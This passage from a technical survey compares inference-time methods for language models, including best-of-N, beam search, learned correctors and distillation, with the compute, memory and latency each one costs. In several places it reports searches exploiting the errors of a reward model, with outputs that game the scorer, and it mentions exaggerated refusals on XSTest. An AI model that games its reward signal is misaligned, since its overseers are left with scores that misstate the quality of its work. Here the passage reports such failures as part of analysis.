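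They then tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers in two ways. STaR keeps only the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other method, a single-model variant of Welleck and colleagues' method, pairs wrong answers with separately written right ones. The table gives percentages of all problems.

| Training data | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
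|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions (STaR) | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong and right answers paired | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pairs plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

Training a model only on wrong drafts gives it no examples of when to leave a draft unchanged. Adding correct drafts to the training data solves this problem, but the model may then leave wrong drafts unchanged too. In the last row, the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one.

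Kumar and colleagues identify two causes of these failures. The first is that the model learns to correct a fixed collection of mistakes, while its own mistakes change during training. In their tests, the correction rate on the fixed collection kept rising while the rate on the model's new drafts fell. The second cause is collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer on the first attempt and then barely edits it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also allows collapse. If the reward is the sum of the scores for both attempts, the model gets as much reward for repeating a good first answer as for making a useful correction.

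SCoRe trains a model with reinforcement learning on its own current answers, in two stages. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempt, while a KL penalty keeps its first attempt close to the original model's. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus if the second is better than the first. A program checks the answers during training, but the finished model has to determine whether its answer needs correcting without the program's help.

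After this training, the second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first on MATH. The original model's second attempt had been 11.2 points less accurate than its first, so Kumar and colleagues describe the improvement as 15.6 points. Most of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of problems instead of 15.8%. The net gain of 4.4 points implies that the model corrected a wrong answer on 5.8% of problems, up from 4.6%.

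### Correctors of 2026

Two recent designs build this restraint into training. *Generate Then Correct*, a March 2026 paper on extracting opinions from review sentences, trains a corrector of the same size as the reference model. Developers can weight training drafts that are already correct differently from faulty ones. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) adds a 34-million-parameter module to a frozen 4.65-billion-parameter Gemma model. The module adjusts the score of each possible next token rather than rewriting drafts. A KL term in training keeps the adjusted model close to the original where the original is right. Unlike Aligner, this module needs access to the reference model's internal activations.

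Factual errors call for knowledge that neither model may have. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, therefore give the rewriting model evidence from a web search. Their system works in a loop:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. The system searches for evidence on each claim and estimates how well all the evidence together supports it.
3. A rewriting model receives the answer, the false or unverified claims, and the evidence on the false ones.
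4. The system keeps the new answer only if a larger share of its claims has support. It stops when that share is high enough or no longer rises.

The rewriting model is an instruction-following model with no special training. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested four such models on answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives the share of supported claims before and after correction, along with a baseline in which the model rewrites the answer from its own knowledge.

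| Model | Original answers | Rewritten from own knowledge | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite-4.0-small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

For the first three models, simple rewriting did about as well as the full system. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that the models may have seen similar Reddit discussions in training. Each model also helped assess the claims, so the scores for the original answers differ. The same assessment procedure guided the corrections and measured the results, so its errors could inflate the gains.

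Two further tests checked whether correction damages content that is already correct. In the first, the system received 100 true statements together with supporting and conflicting evidence. A separate AI judge found that FactCorrector changed the meaning of 13% of them with Mixtral, 22% with Granite and 40% with Llama. Rewriting from the model's own knowledge changed the meaning of 70% to 83% of them.

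In the second test, people examined 30 corrected answers, which had originally contained an average of 2.3 false and 4.4 true claims. FactCorrector corrected 67% of the false claims but lost 28% of the true ones, or about 1.6 false claims fixed and 1.2 true claims lost per answer. A missing true claim usually does less harm than a false one, but the share of supported claims does not reflect this loss.

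Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a 5B corrector on about 14,000 examples from their system. It writes a correction in a single call, without a search. On a scale from −2 to 2, the corrector's relative gain in supported claims was 0.25 with Llama as the assessor, close to the full system's 0.27. With gpt-oss-120b as the assessor, the gain was 0.08 for the corrector and 0.36 for the full system. The value of retrieved evidence is uncertain because it depends heavily on which model assesses the claims.

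### What takes the place of N

An operator can try to improve the answers from best-of-N by raising N, and those from learned correction by using a larger corrector, training it on more or better data, or running more rounds of correction.

A larger corrector usually helps, but not always. In Aligner's results, harmlessness rose with each step in size, while average helpfulness on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA rose from 17.9% to 21.9% and then fell to 20.2%. The 2B corrector is based on Gemma and the two larger ones on Llama2, so size is not the only difference. With Stream Aligner on MATH, an 8B corrector improved Llama3-8B-Instruct nearly twice as much as a 2B corrector did. But for Llama3-70B-Instruct, a 70B corrector gained 3.6 points after 15 rounds, almost the same as the 8B corrector.

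There is less evidence on training data, but the source of the drafts matters. When only wrong drafts were corrected, the accuracy of Welleck and colleagues' system on GSM8K was 24.0%, but it was 17.6% when the training pool left out the corrector's own attempts. When the corrector worked on GPT-3, training it on GPT-3's drafts instead of GPT-Neo's raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.9%.

Repeated correction has quickly diminishing returns. On the mixed arithmetic problems, Welleck and colleagues' corrector achieved 73.5% accuracy after one round and 74.3% after five. If a corrector fixed the same fraction $f$ of wrong drafts and spoiled the same fraction $s$ of correct ones in every round, accuracy would approach $f/(f+s)$. On these problems, $f$ was about 57% and $s$ about 10%, so the limit would be 86%, and five rounds would practically reach it.

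The simple formula fails because the errors that survive the first round are harder to fix. The corrector also always chose the most probable next token, so once it had returned a program unchanged, it would return the same program in every later round. When GPT-3 gave the corrector new information, in the form of written feedback after each round, accuracy rose to 81.8%, although GPT-3 had seen the correct solutions and may have revealed them in its feedback.

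More rounds also give a corrector more chances to make a good answer worse. FactCorrector limits this risk by keeping the previous version unless the new one scores higher. For open-ended answers, a reward model could provide the score, but its errors would then affect which version is kept, as they affect the choice of answer in best-of-N.

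## Compute, memory and latency of the three methods

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token it processes or generates. The compute a method needs is therefore roughly proportional to the number of tokens each of its models handles times that model's parameter count, summed over its models.

### Counting operations

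Take a reference model with 8 billion parameters (8B), a 200-token prompt and a 500-token answer. The scorers also have 8 billion parameters, and the corrector has 2 billion. A single answer puts 700 tokens through the reference model, which takes 11.2 trillion operations. For best-of-N with a prompt of $p$ tokens and answers of $a$ tokens, the total is

$$2P_{\text{ref}}\,(p + Na) + 2P_{\text{s}}\,N(p + a)$$

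where $P_{\text{ref}}$ and $P_{\text{s}}$ are the numbers of parameters of the reference model and the scorer. The reference model reads the prompt once and writes N answers. The scorer reads the prompt again with every answer, unless it keeps the prompt in its cache.

| Method | Tokens through the reference model | Tokens through the second model | Cost relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
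| One answer | 700 | none | 1 |
| Best-of-16 | 8,200 | 11,200 | 27.7 |
| Best-of-16, scorer reads the prompt once | 8,200 | 8,200 | 23.4 |
| Blockwise best-of-6, blocks of 32 tokens | 3,200 | 3,200 | 9.1 |
| One correction | 700 | 1,200 | 1.4 |

The blockwise figure depends on caching. The scorer reads 3,200 tokens if it keeps its KV cache for the text already chosen. Without the cache, it rereads the prompt and all earlier blocks for every candidate, for a total of 45,240 tokens over sixteen rounds. Compute then rises to 69 times that of a single answer, well above best-of-16. Blocks of 100 tokens would reduce this to 26 times, because the scorer would reread the text less often.

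Beam search with W = 4 and K = 4 generates as many tokens as best-of-16. With cached prefixes, it uses 23.4 times as much compute as a single answer, the same as best-of-16 with a cached prompt.

The corrector adds little compute because it is small and runs once. It reads the prompt and the draft and writes 500 tokens, but each token takes a quarter of the compute it would in the reference model. An 8B corrector would raise the total from 1.4 to 2.7.

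A smaller scorer reduces compute only up to a point. With a 1-billion-parameter scorer, best-of-16 takes 13.7 times as much compute as generating one answer, and blockwise best-of-6 takes 5.1 times as much. Even if scoring took no compute, these figures would fall only to 11.7 and 4.6, because the reference model still has to write all the candidates. A smaller scorer may also lower accuracy too much to justify the saving, since on GSM8K the choice of reward model affected accuracy far more than the choice of N.

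This count leaves out attention, the step in which the model uses earlier tokens to process each new one. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, attention adds about 2% at 700 tokens. At about 30,000 tokens, it doubles the compute for each further token, so the count is too low for long chains of reasoning.

### From operations to seconds

A method that needs 28 times the arithmetic may take only slightly longer on an idle chip. The chip from the first section loads the weights of an 8B model in 4 milliseconds. If it performs 500 trillion operations a second in practice, it can do the arithmetic for about 125 sequences in that time. Writing sixteen answers together therefore takes 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.0 for one, and the extra time comes from reading sixteen caches instead of one.

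Scoring is fast because the scorer processes finished text in parallel. Scoring sixteen answers with their prompts takes 0.36 seconds, although it accounts for more than half of the operations in best-of-16.

The table gives the delays for an idle chip if every answer has exactly 500 tokens.

| Method | First visible text | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.01 s | 2.0 s |
| Best-of-16 | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
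| Blockwise best-of-6 | 0.15 s | 2.2 s |
| Correction of the finished draft | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Correction sentence by sentence | 0.1 s | 2.5 s |

One correction takes as long as best-of-16 but uses about a twentieth of the operations. The corrector can't start until the draft is complete, and then it has to generate its tokens one after another. A sentence-level corrector such as Stream Aligner can show its first words after one drafted sentence (25 tokens here), but it doesn't finish the full response any earlier.

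Blockwise selection can show each block immediately after choosing it, but only when W = 1. With several beams, the system can safely show only the text that all surviving beams share, and sometimes they share nothing until late in the search.

Answers differ in length, and best-of-N has to wait for the longest one. If the lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, the longest of sixteen averages about 765 tokens. The wait then grows from 2.5 to about 3.6 seconds. Capping the length shortens the wait but may cut off good answers. AdaBoN adds a second round of generation, so it has to wait for the longest answer twice.

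On a busy server, requests from other users keep the chip's arithmetic units occupied, so the operation count becomes a better guide to how much capacity each method uses. At full load, the same chip could serve at most 45 single answers a second, 31 with correction, five with blockwise best-of-6 and 1.6 with best-of-16. Best-of-16 delays one user by half a second on an idle chip, but on a full one it can take up as much capacity as 28 single answers.

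### Memory

The methods use memory for the additional model's weights and for the KV cache. At two bytes per weight, an 8B scorer adds 16 gigabytes and a 2B corrector adds 4.

The key-value cache takes 128 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 90 megabytes for one prompt with its answer. In best-of-16, the sixteen samples can share the cache for the 200-token prompt, but each needs its own for the answer. Together they take just over a gigabyte. The scorer needs its cache only while it is processing text.

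Blockwise best-of-6 needs much less memory because its six candidates share all the text chosen so far and differ only in the current block. The cache holds at most 860 tokens, or 110 megabytes, in each of the two models. The cache grows with more beams, since beams that diverge early share little besides the prompt. Memory therefore depends mainly on W, while the amount of generated text depends on W times K.

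A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the weights and the caches for about 700 single answers at once, 220 blockwise requests or 45 best-of-16 requests. Speculative rejection instead fills the memory with short openings of answers, then drops the weak ones.

At 32,000 tokens, each answer needs 4 gigabytes of cache, so sixteen answers need 64 gigabytes, which no longer fits in memory alongside the two models. The chip also has to read those caches for every new token. Near the end of such an answer, a pass takes about 20 milliseconds for sixteen samples and 5 milliseconds for one. With answers this long, parallel samples therefore add substantial latency even on an idle machine.

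Search can also save memory by replacing a large model with a small one. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3B model guided by a 7B process reward model with a single answer from a 32B model of the same family. With eight candidates per step, the small model scored slightly higher than the large one on GSM8K (94.7% against 93.9%), but lower on MATH-500 (76.2% against 80.3%) and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems (30.4% against 32.7%). By the operation count, the search needs up to 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the large model, but the weights of its two models take only about 20 gigabytes, compared with 64 for the large model.

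### Idle time in beam search

The delays above assume blocks of equal length. Beam search for mathematics usually ends each block at the end of a reasoning step, and steps vary in length. The system can't choose the best candidates until the slowest one has finished its step and been scored, so the others wait.

Jeong and colleagues measured this waiting in a 3B model that worked on one problem at a time, with four or eight candidates per step. The median share of running time spent waiting was between about 20% and 55%, depending on the dataset and the number of candidates, and it was larger for harder problems.

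One remedy is speculative execution. A candidate that finishes its step early starts the next one immediately, on the assumption that the system will select it. This removes most of the waiting but uses extra computation on candidates that the system then discards. With four candidates per step, the number of active candidates per request rose from about three to six, and the scorer ran two to three times as often. Speculation reduced latency when the server had few requests but increased it when the server had many. Jeong and colleagues put the crossover at about 8 simultaneous requests in one place and at 32 in another.

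Their own system, SpecScale, keeps speculation but cuts the waste in three ways:

1. It stops a candidate as soon as enough others have outscored it, since that candidate can no longer survive the selection. It also ends the step early if enough candidates have a perfect score.
2. It runs the model only once for candidates whose text is still identical, then draws a separate next token for each. Between 25% and 50% of the tokens were common to several candidates, even at a temperature of 0.8.
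3. It collects finished steps and scores them together, usually once about 2,048 tokens have accumulated. Beyond that size, larger batches hardly raised the scorer's speed.

On MATH-500 with eight candidates, throughput was 1.51 times that of ordinary beam search with a 3B reference model and 1.43 times with a 7B model. Accuracy stayed about the same, changing by −0.6 to +1.4 percentage points across three datasets. The gains were smaller for Llama models, partly because their steps received fewer perfect scores and the system could end fewer steps early.

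With the 7B model and four candidates, SpecScale served 1.6 requests a second at about 75 milliseconds per output token. FastTTS, an earlier system for speculative search that Jeong and colleagues rebuilt for this comparison, served half as many at a similar latency. At 75 milliseconds per token, a 500-token answer still takes at least 37 seconds, compared with two seconds on the idle chip.

Latency also rises with the number of candidates. At 32 candidates per step, ordinary beam search took about 330 milliseconds per token, while SpecScale took about 195 and used 22% less cache memory. In ordinary beam search, the cache grew roughly in proportion to the number of candidates. This fits the calculation above, because Jeong and colleagues kept K at 4 and added candidates by raising W.

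In their timings of ordinary beam search with a 7B reference model and a 7B scorer, generation took about 2.3 times as long as scoring, so scoring made up more than a quarter of the total. The calculation for an idle chip gives a scoring share of about 5% for blockwise best-of-6. The server in this test handled up to 32 requests together, which uses much of the chip's spare arithmetic capacity, so the number of operations again affects latency.

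### Sharing a server with other requests

Requests with the same number of samples can take very different times on different days, depending on server load. Jacobson and colleagues distinguish two effects of load. Each step can take longer when a server advances more sequences together, which slows every token. New requests also have to queue when the server is full, which delays the first token.

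The second effect can appear suddenly. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B on a cluster of eight machines. Requests began to queue at about three per second, and latency grew sharply between three and four per second, while the time per output token stayed nearly constant at 163 milliseconds. If every request required sixteen samples instead of one, simple division suggests that queueing would begin at about one request every five seconds.

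Below that limit, extra work on some requests can barely delay the others. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested this by sending bursts of 56 requests to a single GPU running Qwen3-8B. Switching 42 of the background requests from short answers to long chains of reasoning delayed the measured short answers by only 0.15 seconds on average. The number of requests stayed the same, so the test doesn't show what happens when each request becomes sixteen.

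Latency also depends on where the scorer runs. Scoring is a form of prefill, and according to *Scaling LLM Inference via Parallelism* (2026), long prefills can delay both the first token and all later ones when they share hardware with users' decoding. A reward model that reads sixteen answers in one batch could therefore interrupt other users' answers for a third of a second. Running the scorer on a separate chip avoids this, but that chip sits idle when there is nothing to score.

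Raw throughput is a poor target for a chat service. Operators increasingly use goodput, the number of requests per second that meet a latency limit. Best-of-N lowers goodput by using capacity and by making each request more likely to miss the limit.

### A method timed from start to finish

AlignBeam, a safety method by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), shows how much the software matters. A small, well-aligned model influences the first few tokens of three candidate answers. The rest is best-of-3 sampling, in which the reference model completes all three answers on its own and a 3B judge model picks the safest.

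On a single 96-gigabyte GPU, the time for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds, a factor of 5.1, although by the reasoning above three answers should take little longer than one. Completing the answers took about 69% of the total, or nearly 12 seconds, which is what one would expect if the system wrote them one after another. The guided opening took another 30%, although it covers only six tokens. The two models use different vocabularies, and translating between them at each token is probably slow.

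Chawla and colleagues report slowdowns of 4.6 to 6.6 times for four of their five pairs of models. The 6.6 figure is doubtful because it is for a mathematics model whose times, 5.6 and 25.8 seconds, differ by a factor of 4.6. A faster setting with one candidate and no judge takes about twice as long as the plain model and, by their estimate, keeps around 80% of the safety gain.

The extra candidates may not be worth the compute they require. When Chawla and colleagues skipped the judge and returned the candidate that the mixed probabilities favoured, refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 94.4% to 97.9%. The judge mainly prevented needless refusals, which rose from 40.0% to 46.4% without it on XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution.

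### Moving the cost into training

An operator who always uses the same N can use distillation, which trains the model to write the kind of answer that best-of-N would have selected. The model then writes one answer per request, and the user sees it from the first token.

Fine-tuning a model on the winning answers from best-of-N sampling is a way to avoid generating N answers per prompt at inference. With unlimited data, the fine-tuned model would reproduce the best-of-N distribution exactly. In practice, Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement, because the method learns from one answer in N and discards the information in the others.

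BoNBoN, their own method, also uses the worst answer. It relies on the fact that best-of-N changes the relative probability of the best and worst of N samples by a known amount. In logarithms, the average change is

$$g_N = (N-1)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

This follows from the factor $N F^{N-1}$ by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability. The logarithm of the percentile averages $-1/N$ for the best of N samples and $-\sum_{k=1}^{N} 1/k$ for the worst, and multiplying the difference by $N-1$ gives the formula. For N = 8 it comes to 18.1 nats. The training loss is

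$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_+)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_\theta(y_-)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)} - g_N\right)^2\right]$$

where $y_+$ is the best answer, $y_-$ the worst and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The second term alone is not enough. The model can satisfy it by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one loses more, and the lost probability tends to go to very long answers. The first term prevents this by keeping the best answer likely. Gui and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which makes the two terms about equally large.

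The experiments used Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the conversations, the model trained with N = 8 won about 85% of comparisons with the reference model, against a ceiling of 88.9% for best-of-8 itself. DPO and IPO models could reach similar win rates, but their answers were nearly twice as long as the reference model's. The reward model that chose the training answers also scored the results, so these experiments can't reveal reward hacking.

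Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise the KL divergence between the trained model and the best-of-N distribution, averaged over the trained model's own answers. Written out with the same factor $N F^{N-1}$, this is equivalent to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log F(y \mid x)\right] - \frac{1}{N-1}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

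which is the usual KL-penalised objective with the logarithm of the percentile as the reward. The reward is −4.6 for an answer at the 1st percentile, −0.69 for a median one and −0.01 at the 99th percentile. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to avoid bad answers. Best-of-N remained the most effective method in the experiments of Amini and colleagues. The distilled model came closest to it and did better than models trained with the standard objective.

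*BOND* (2024) avoids sampling many answers per prompt. Its practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly distils the better of two samples from an anchor model, whose weights are a moving average of the trained model's weights. Taking the better of two answers from a best-of-2 model gives best-of-4, so ten rounds of perfect distillation would reach best-of-1,024 with only two samples per prompt in each round. In practice, distillation is imperfect, and the moving anchor makes it harder to tell which N the model has reached. Continued training could also take the model past the point where the reward model is reliable.

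Distillation gives up some of best-of-N's advantages. The limit on how much more likely best-of-N can make an answer no longer holds exactly, because training only approximates the target. The operator also can't lower N for one request. Nor can the operator quickly replace a faulty reward model, because any errors it made are now in the distilled model's weights.

### When distillation pays for itself

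The cost model gives a rough number of requests after which distillation is cheaper. Let $T$ be the number of training prompts, $c$ the cost of best-of-N relative to a single answer, and $t$ the cost of training on one prompt in the same unit. Preparing the model costs $T(c+t)$, and each later request saves $c-1$. The break-even point is

$$B = T\,\frac{c+t}{c-1}$$

For best-of-8 in the running case, $c$ is 14. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a loss like BoNBoN's takes another two to compute the reference model's probabilities, so $t$ is 8 for one pass over the best and worst answers with their prompts. With 100,000 training prompts, close to the 107,000 conversations that Gui and colleagues used, the result is about 170,000 requests, which a service with one request per second receives in two days. With the 14,764 prompts in their summary data, it would be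 about 25,000 requests.

Distillation always breaks even at close to as many requests as there are training prompts, because preparing the data takes the same work as serving best-of-N for that many requests. Failed training runs and tests of the new model raise this number and could easily multiply it. A large service with a stable reward model still recovers the compute quickly. For a service that handles a few thousand requests, or changes its standards every month, best-of-N probably uses less compute. A corrector such as Aligner also takes compute to train, but its operator can reuse it with other reference models.

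### Training a model for the selection that follows

In InfAlign, by contrast, Balashankar and colleagues assume that the operator will keep using best-of-N and ask how to train the model so that the selected answer is as good as possible.

A model that gives better single answers can do worse when each model selects the best of several. Suppose model A's answers are always at the 70th percentile of the reference model's quality, while model B's are at the 90th percentile half the time and at the 30th otherwise. With one answer each, A beats the reference model in 70% of comparisons and B in 60%. If all three models use best-of-4, A wins only 24% of the time, because its four answers are equally good and the reference model's best of four is usually better. B wins 62% of the time, because at least one of its four answers is nearly always at the 90th percentile.

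InfAlign rewards this kind of variety in three steps:

1. For each training prompt, the reference model writes 100 answers, and the reward model scores them. An answer's reward during training is its percentile $u$ among these 100, from 0 to 1, instead of its raw score.
2. The system transforms the percentile. For best-of-4, Balashankar and colleagues use $e^{10u}$, which makes the step from the 90th to the 100th percentile worth almost a hundred times as much as the step from 0 to the median.
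3. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then trains the model on the transformed reward.

A suitable transformation provably exists for any selection procedure. For best-of-N, the trade-off between win rate and divergence doesn't depend on the language model or the reward model, provided no two answers tie. The operator can therefore compare transformations by calculation, without training a model for each one. Both these calculations and the experiments favoured $e^{5u}$ for best-of-2 and $e^{10u}$ for best-of-4.

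The experiments used PaLM 2 models, with a larger one as a separate judge. With best-of-4 at inference, InfAlign's win rate was up to 3% higher than that of the best competing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. The competing methods included BoNBoN and BOND. Distillation uses the logarithm of the percentile, which is close to ideal for a model that will write one answer, but not for one whose answers then go through another selection.

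The same approach works for the worst of N answers. An attacker may repeat a harmful request until the model complies, so a developer may want to improve the worst answer in a series. A transformation that gives most weight to the low percentiles raised the worst-of-N win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%.

InfAlign adds training compute without reducing the compute needed for each request. In the running case, generating and scoring 100 answers to a training prompt takes as much compute as 172 single answers, before any reinforcement learning begins. Even with 100 answers, the estimated percentiles can be off by up to 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, according to the bound given by Balashankar and colleagues. A percentile also doesn't show whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly, so the gains depend on the same reward model that later selects among the N answers.

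## What experiments at equal compute show

Almost any method that uses more computation can beat a single answer. To rank the methods, an experiment has to give each one the same budget, and the ranking can depend on how that budget is measured.

### What to hold fixed

The simplest budget is the number of generated tokens or complete answers, but it leaves out the models' input. In a chain of revisions, for example, the model processes earlier attempts again before it writes the next one. With a 200-token prompt and four earlier answers of 500 tokens each, one more revision puts 2,700 tokens through the model, while one more parallel sample adds only 500. Two methods that generate the same number of tokens can therefore differ fivefold in operations.

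Counting total operations corrects this, provided the count includes the scorer. Ranking the methods by elapsed time can give yet another order. On the idle chip described in the previous section, writing 64 answers in parallel takes between two and three seconds, while writing 64 successive revisions takes more than two minutes. Beam search is also slower at equal token counts because it has to wait between steps, a delay that Jeong and colleagues measured.

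The choice of settings also affects these comparisons. *SETS* (2025), which proposes a method that combines sampling with self-checking and self-correction, tries all of each method's settings at each budget and plots the best result. This is reasonable, but a method with two adjustable numbers has more combinations to try than best-of-N, which has only one. Unless the experimenters choose the settings on different problems from the ones they report results on, the more flexible method has more chances to score well by luck.

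### Best-of-N against beam search on one task

Snell, Lee and colleagues tested selection, beam search and a trained revision model on the same 500 MATH problems in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). Their reference model was PaLM 2-S*, a Google model now long out of date, but many later studies build on their design.

The researchers first trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public collection of human labels for solution steps, to use as a scorer. Even best-of-N easily exploited the model's errors. They suspect this happened because GPT-4 had written the solutions in PRM800K, and PaLM 2's solutions looked different. They then used the method of *Math-Shepherd*, with 16 solutions per problem and 16 completions from each step, all written by PaLM 2-S*.

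Their best-of-N also differs from the plain version. It adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. For example, two solutions that arrive at 12 with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 beat one that arrives at 15 with a score of 0.9. Beam search used the same weighted vote to choose its final answer. The vote reduces the harm from a single overrated solution, but it works only if different solutions can reach the same answer, which almost never happens in open-ended writing such as a letter to a landlord.

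With a budget of N answers, beam search had N candidates at every step. Snell and colleagues set K to 4 or to the square root of N, and tested budgets of up to 256 answers. They also tried lookahead search, in which the model extends each candidate by one or three steps before the scorer rates it. They counted this extra text toward the budget.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst, although looking ahead should make the scores more accurate. Snell and colleagues attribute both results to search exploiting the scorer. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

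The results vary widely with problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. Snell and colleagues had the reference model attempt each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five equal groups by its success rate. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, but best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. In the hardest group, neither method made much progress. A plausible reason is that the model already solves most easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies the scorer's errors, whereas on harder problems the model rarely reaches the right answer without guidance.

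Snell and colleagues then chose the best search method for each group, using half of the group's problems to choose and the other half to measure. With 16 answers per problem, this did nearly as well as best-of-64. But sorting the problems by difficulty took 2,048 answers per problem, eight times the largest search budget, and they did not count this compute. A second version estimated difficulty from the scorer's ratings instead of the correct answers, but it needed the same 2,048 answers. An operator could therefore get the fourfold reduction in compute if the difficulty of each problem were already known.

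### Parallel attempts and successive revisions

To train the revision model, Snell and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training problem and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Like Welleck and colleagues, they favoured similar texts, choosing a last wrong answer that resembled the right one. At inference time, the model's input includes its four most recent attempts. Its accuracy rose gradually with successive revisions, well beyond the four it was trained on.

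The revision model turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, close to the 35% for Welleck and colleagues' corrector on GSM8K. The system therefore needs a scorer or a majority vote to choose among all the answers in the chain, rather than just returning the last one. With either method, successive revisions narrowly beat the same number of parallel answers from the same model.

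At larger budgets, a mixture of revisions and fresh samples was best, such as 16 chains of eight answers each. The best mixture depended on the problem's difficulty. With 128 answers per problem and a scorer to choose among them, easy problems did best with a single long chain, and harder ones with several shorter chains. Snell and colleagues explain that a revision improves an attempt that is already on the right track, while a fresh sample may produce a different approach.

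With the mixture chosen by difficulty, 64 answers did better than 256 parallel ones. This is a saving in the number of answers generated. By the calculation above, a revision late in a long chain takes about five times as many operations as a parallel sample, so the saving could shrink or disappear at equal operations. A chain of 128 answers would also take more than four minutes on the idle chip.

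The revision model was also fragile. After Snell and colleagues trained another version on its own revision chains with a simple form of reinforcement learning, additional revisions made its results substantially worse.

### A small model with search or a larger model

Snell and colleagues also asked whether the extra computation would be better spent on a larger model. They compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times its size, which gave one answer per problem at temperature zero. Their budget includes pretraining, which takes three times as many operations per token as generation. If the larger model has $M$ times as many parameters and $R$ is the number of tokens generated in service divided by the number of pretraining tokens, the smaller model can use

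$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times its normal inference compute for the same total. For $M = 14$, that is about 258 answers per problem at $R = 0.16$, 63 at $R = 0.79$ and 16 at $R = 22$.

The smaller model generally did better on easy problems and when $R$ was low, and the larger model on the hardest problems and when $R$ was high. An operator choosing between two existing models can't save any pretraining compute, so the second term no longer applies and the smaller model gets only 14 answers. The formula also omits the compute used to train and run the scorer.

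Leaving the scorer's operations out of the compute count can reverse a result. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, needed about half as many operations as Llemma-34B to reach a similar accuracy when both used the same 34B scorer. The published counts seem to leave the scorer out, because they imply about 280 tokens per sampled answer for either model if they cover only the model generating the answers. If the scorer is included and reads every generated token once, the smaller model needs about 1.5 times as many operations as the larger one.

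*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, with the best combination of method and scorer, solved 75.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 71.4% for a single answer from Llama-3.1-405B. It estimates inference compute at $3.07 \times 10^{17}$ operations for the small model and $4.25 \times 10^{17}$ for the large one, using Snell and colleagues' method of counting, which ignores the scorer. A 7B scorer that reads each token once would raise the small model's total to about $1.0 \times 10^{18}$, more than twice that of the large model, although the small model still needs far less memory.

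### Where later studies disagree

Wu and colleagues also compared search with sampling, and search did better at every budget they tested. Their method, REBASE, distributes a fixed number of continuations among all unfinished solutions in proportion to $e^{R/T}$, where $R$ is the scorer's rating and $T$ is a temperature, instead of keeping only the best W prefixes. For example, if three prefixes have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, $T$ is 0.2 and the system can write 16 continuations, the best prefix gets 13, the middle one gets 3 and the worst gets none.

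The table gives accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, with operations in units of $10^{14}$. Both methods end with a weighted vote.

| Reference model | Sampling | Operations | REBASE, 32 answers | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% (256 answers) | 8.70 | 45.0% | 1.36 |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% (256 answers) | 10.0 | 46.8% | 1.48 |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% (64 answers) | 12.1 | 49.2% | 7.08 |

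For the two 7B models, REBASE did slightly better than sampling 256 answers, with about a seventh of the operations. This ratio probably overstates REBASE's advantage, because sampling has strongly diminishing returns and fewer answers might have done almost as well.

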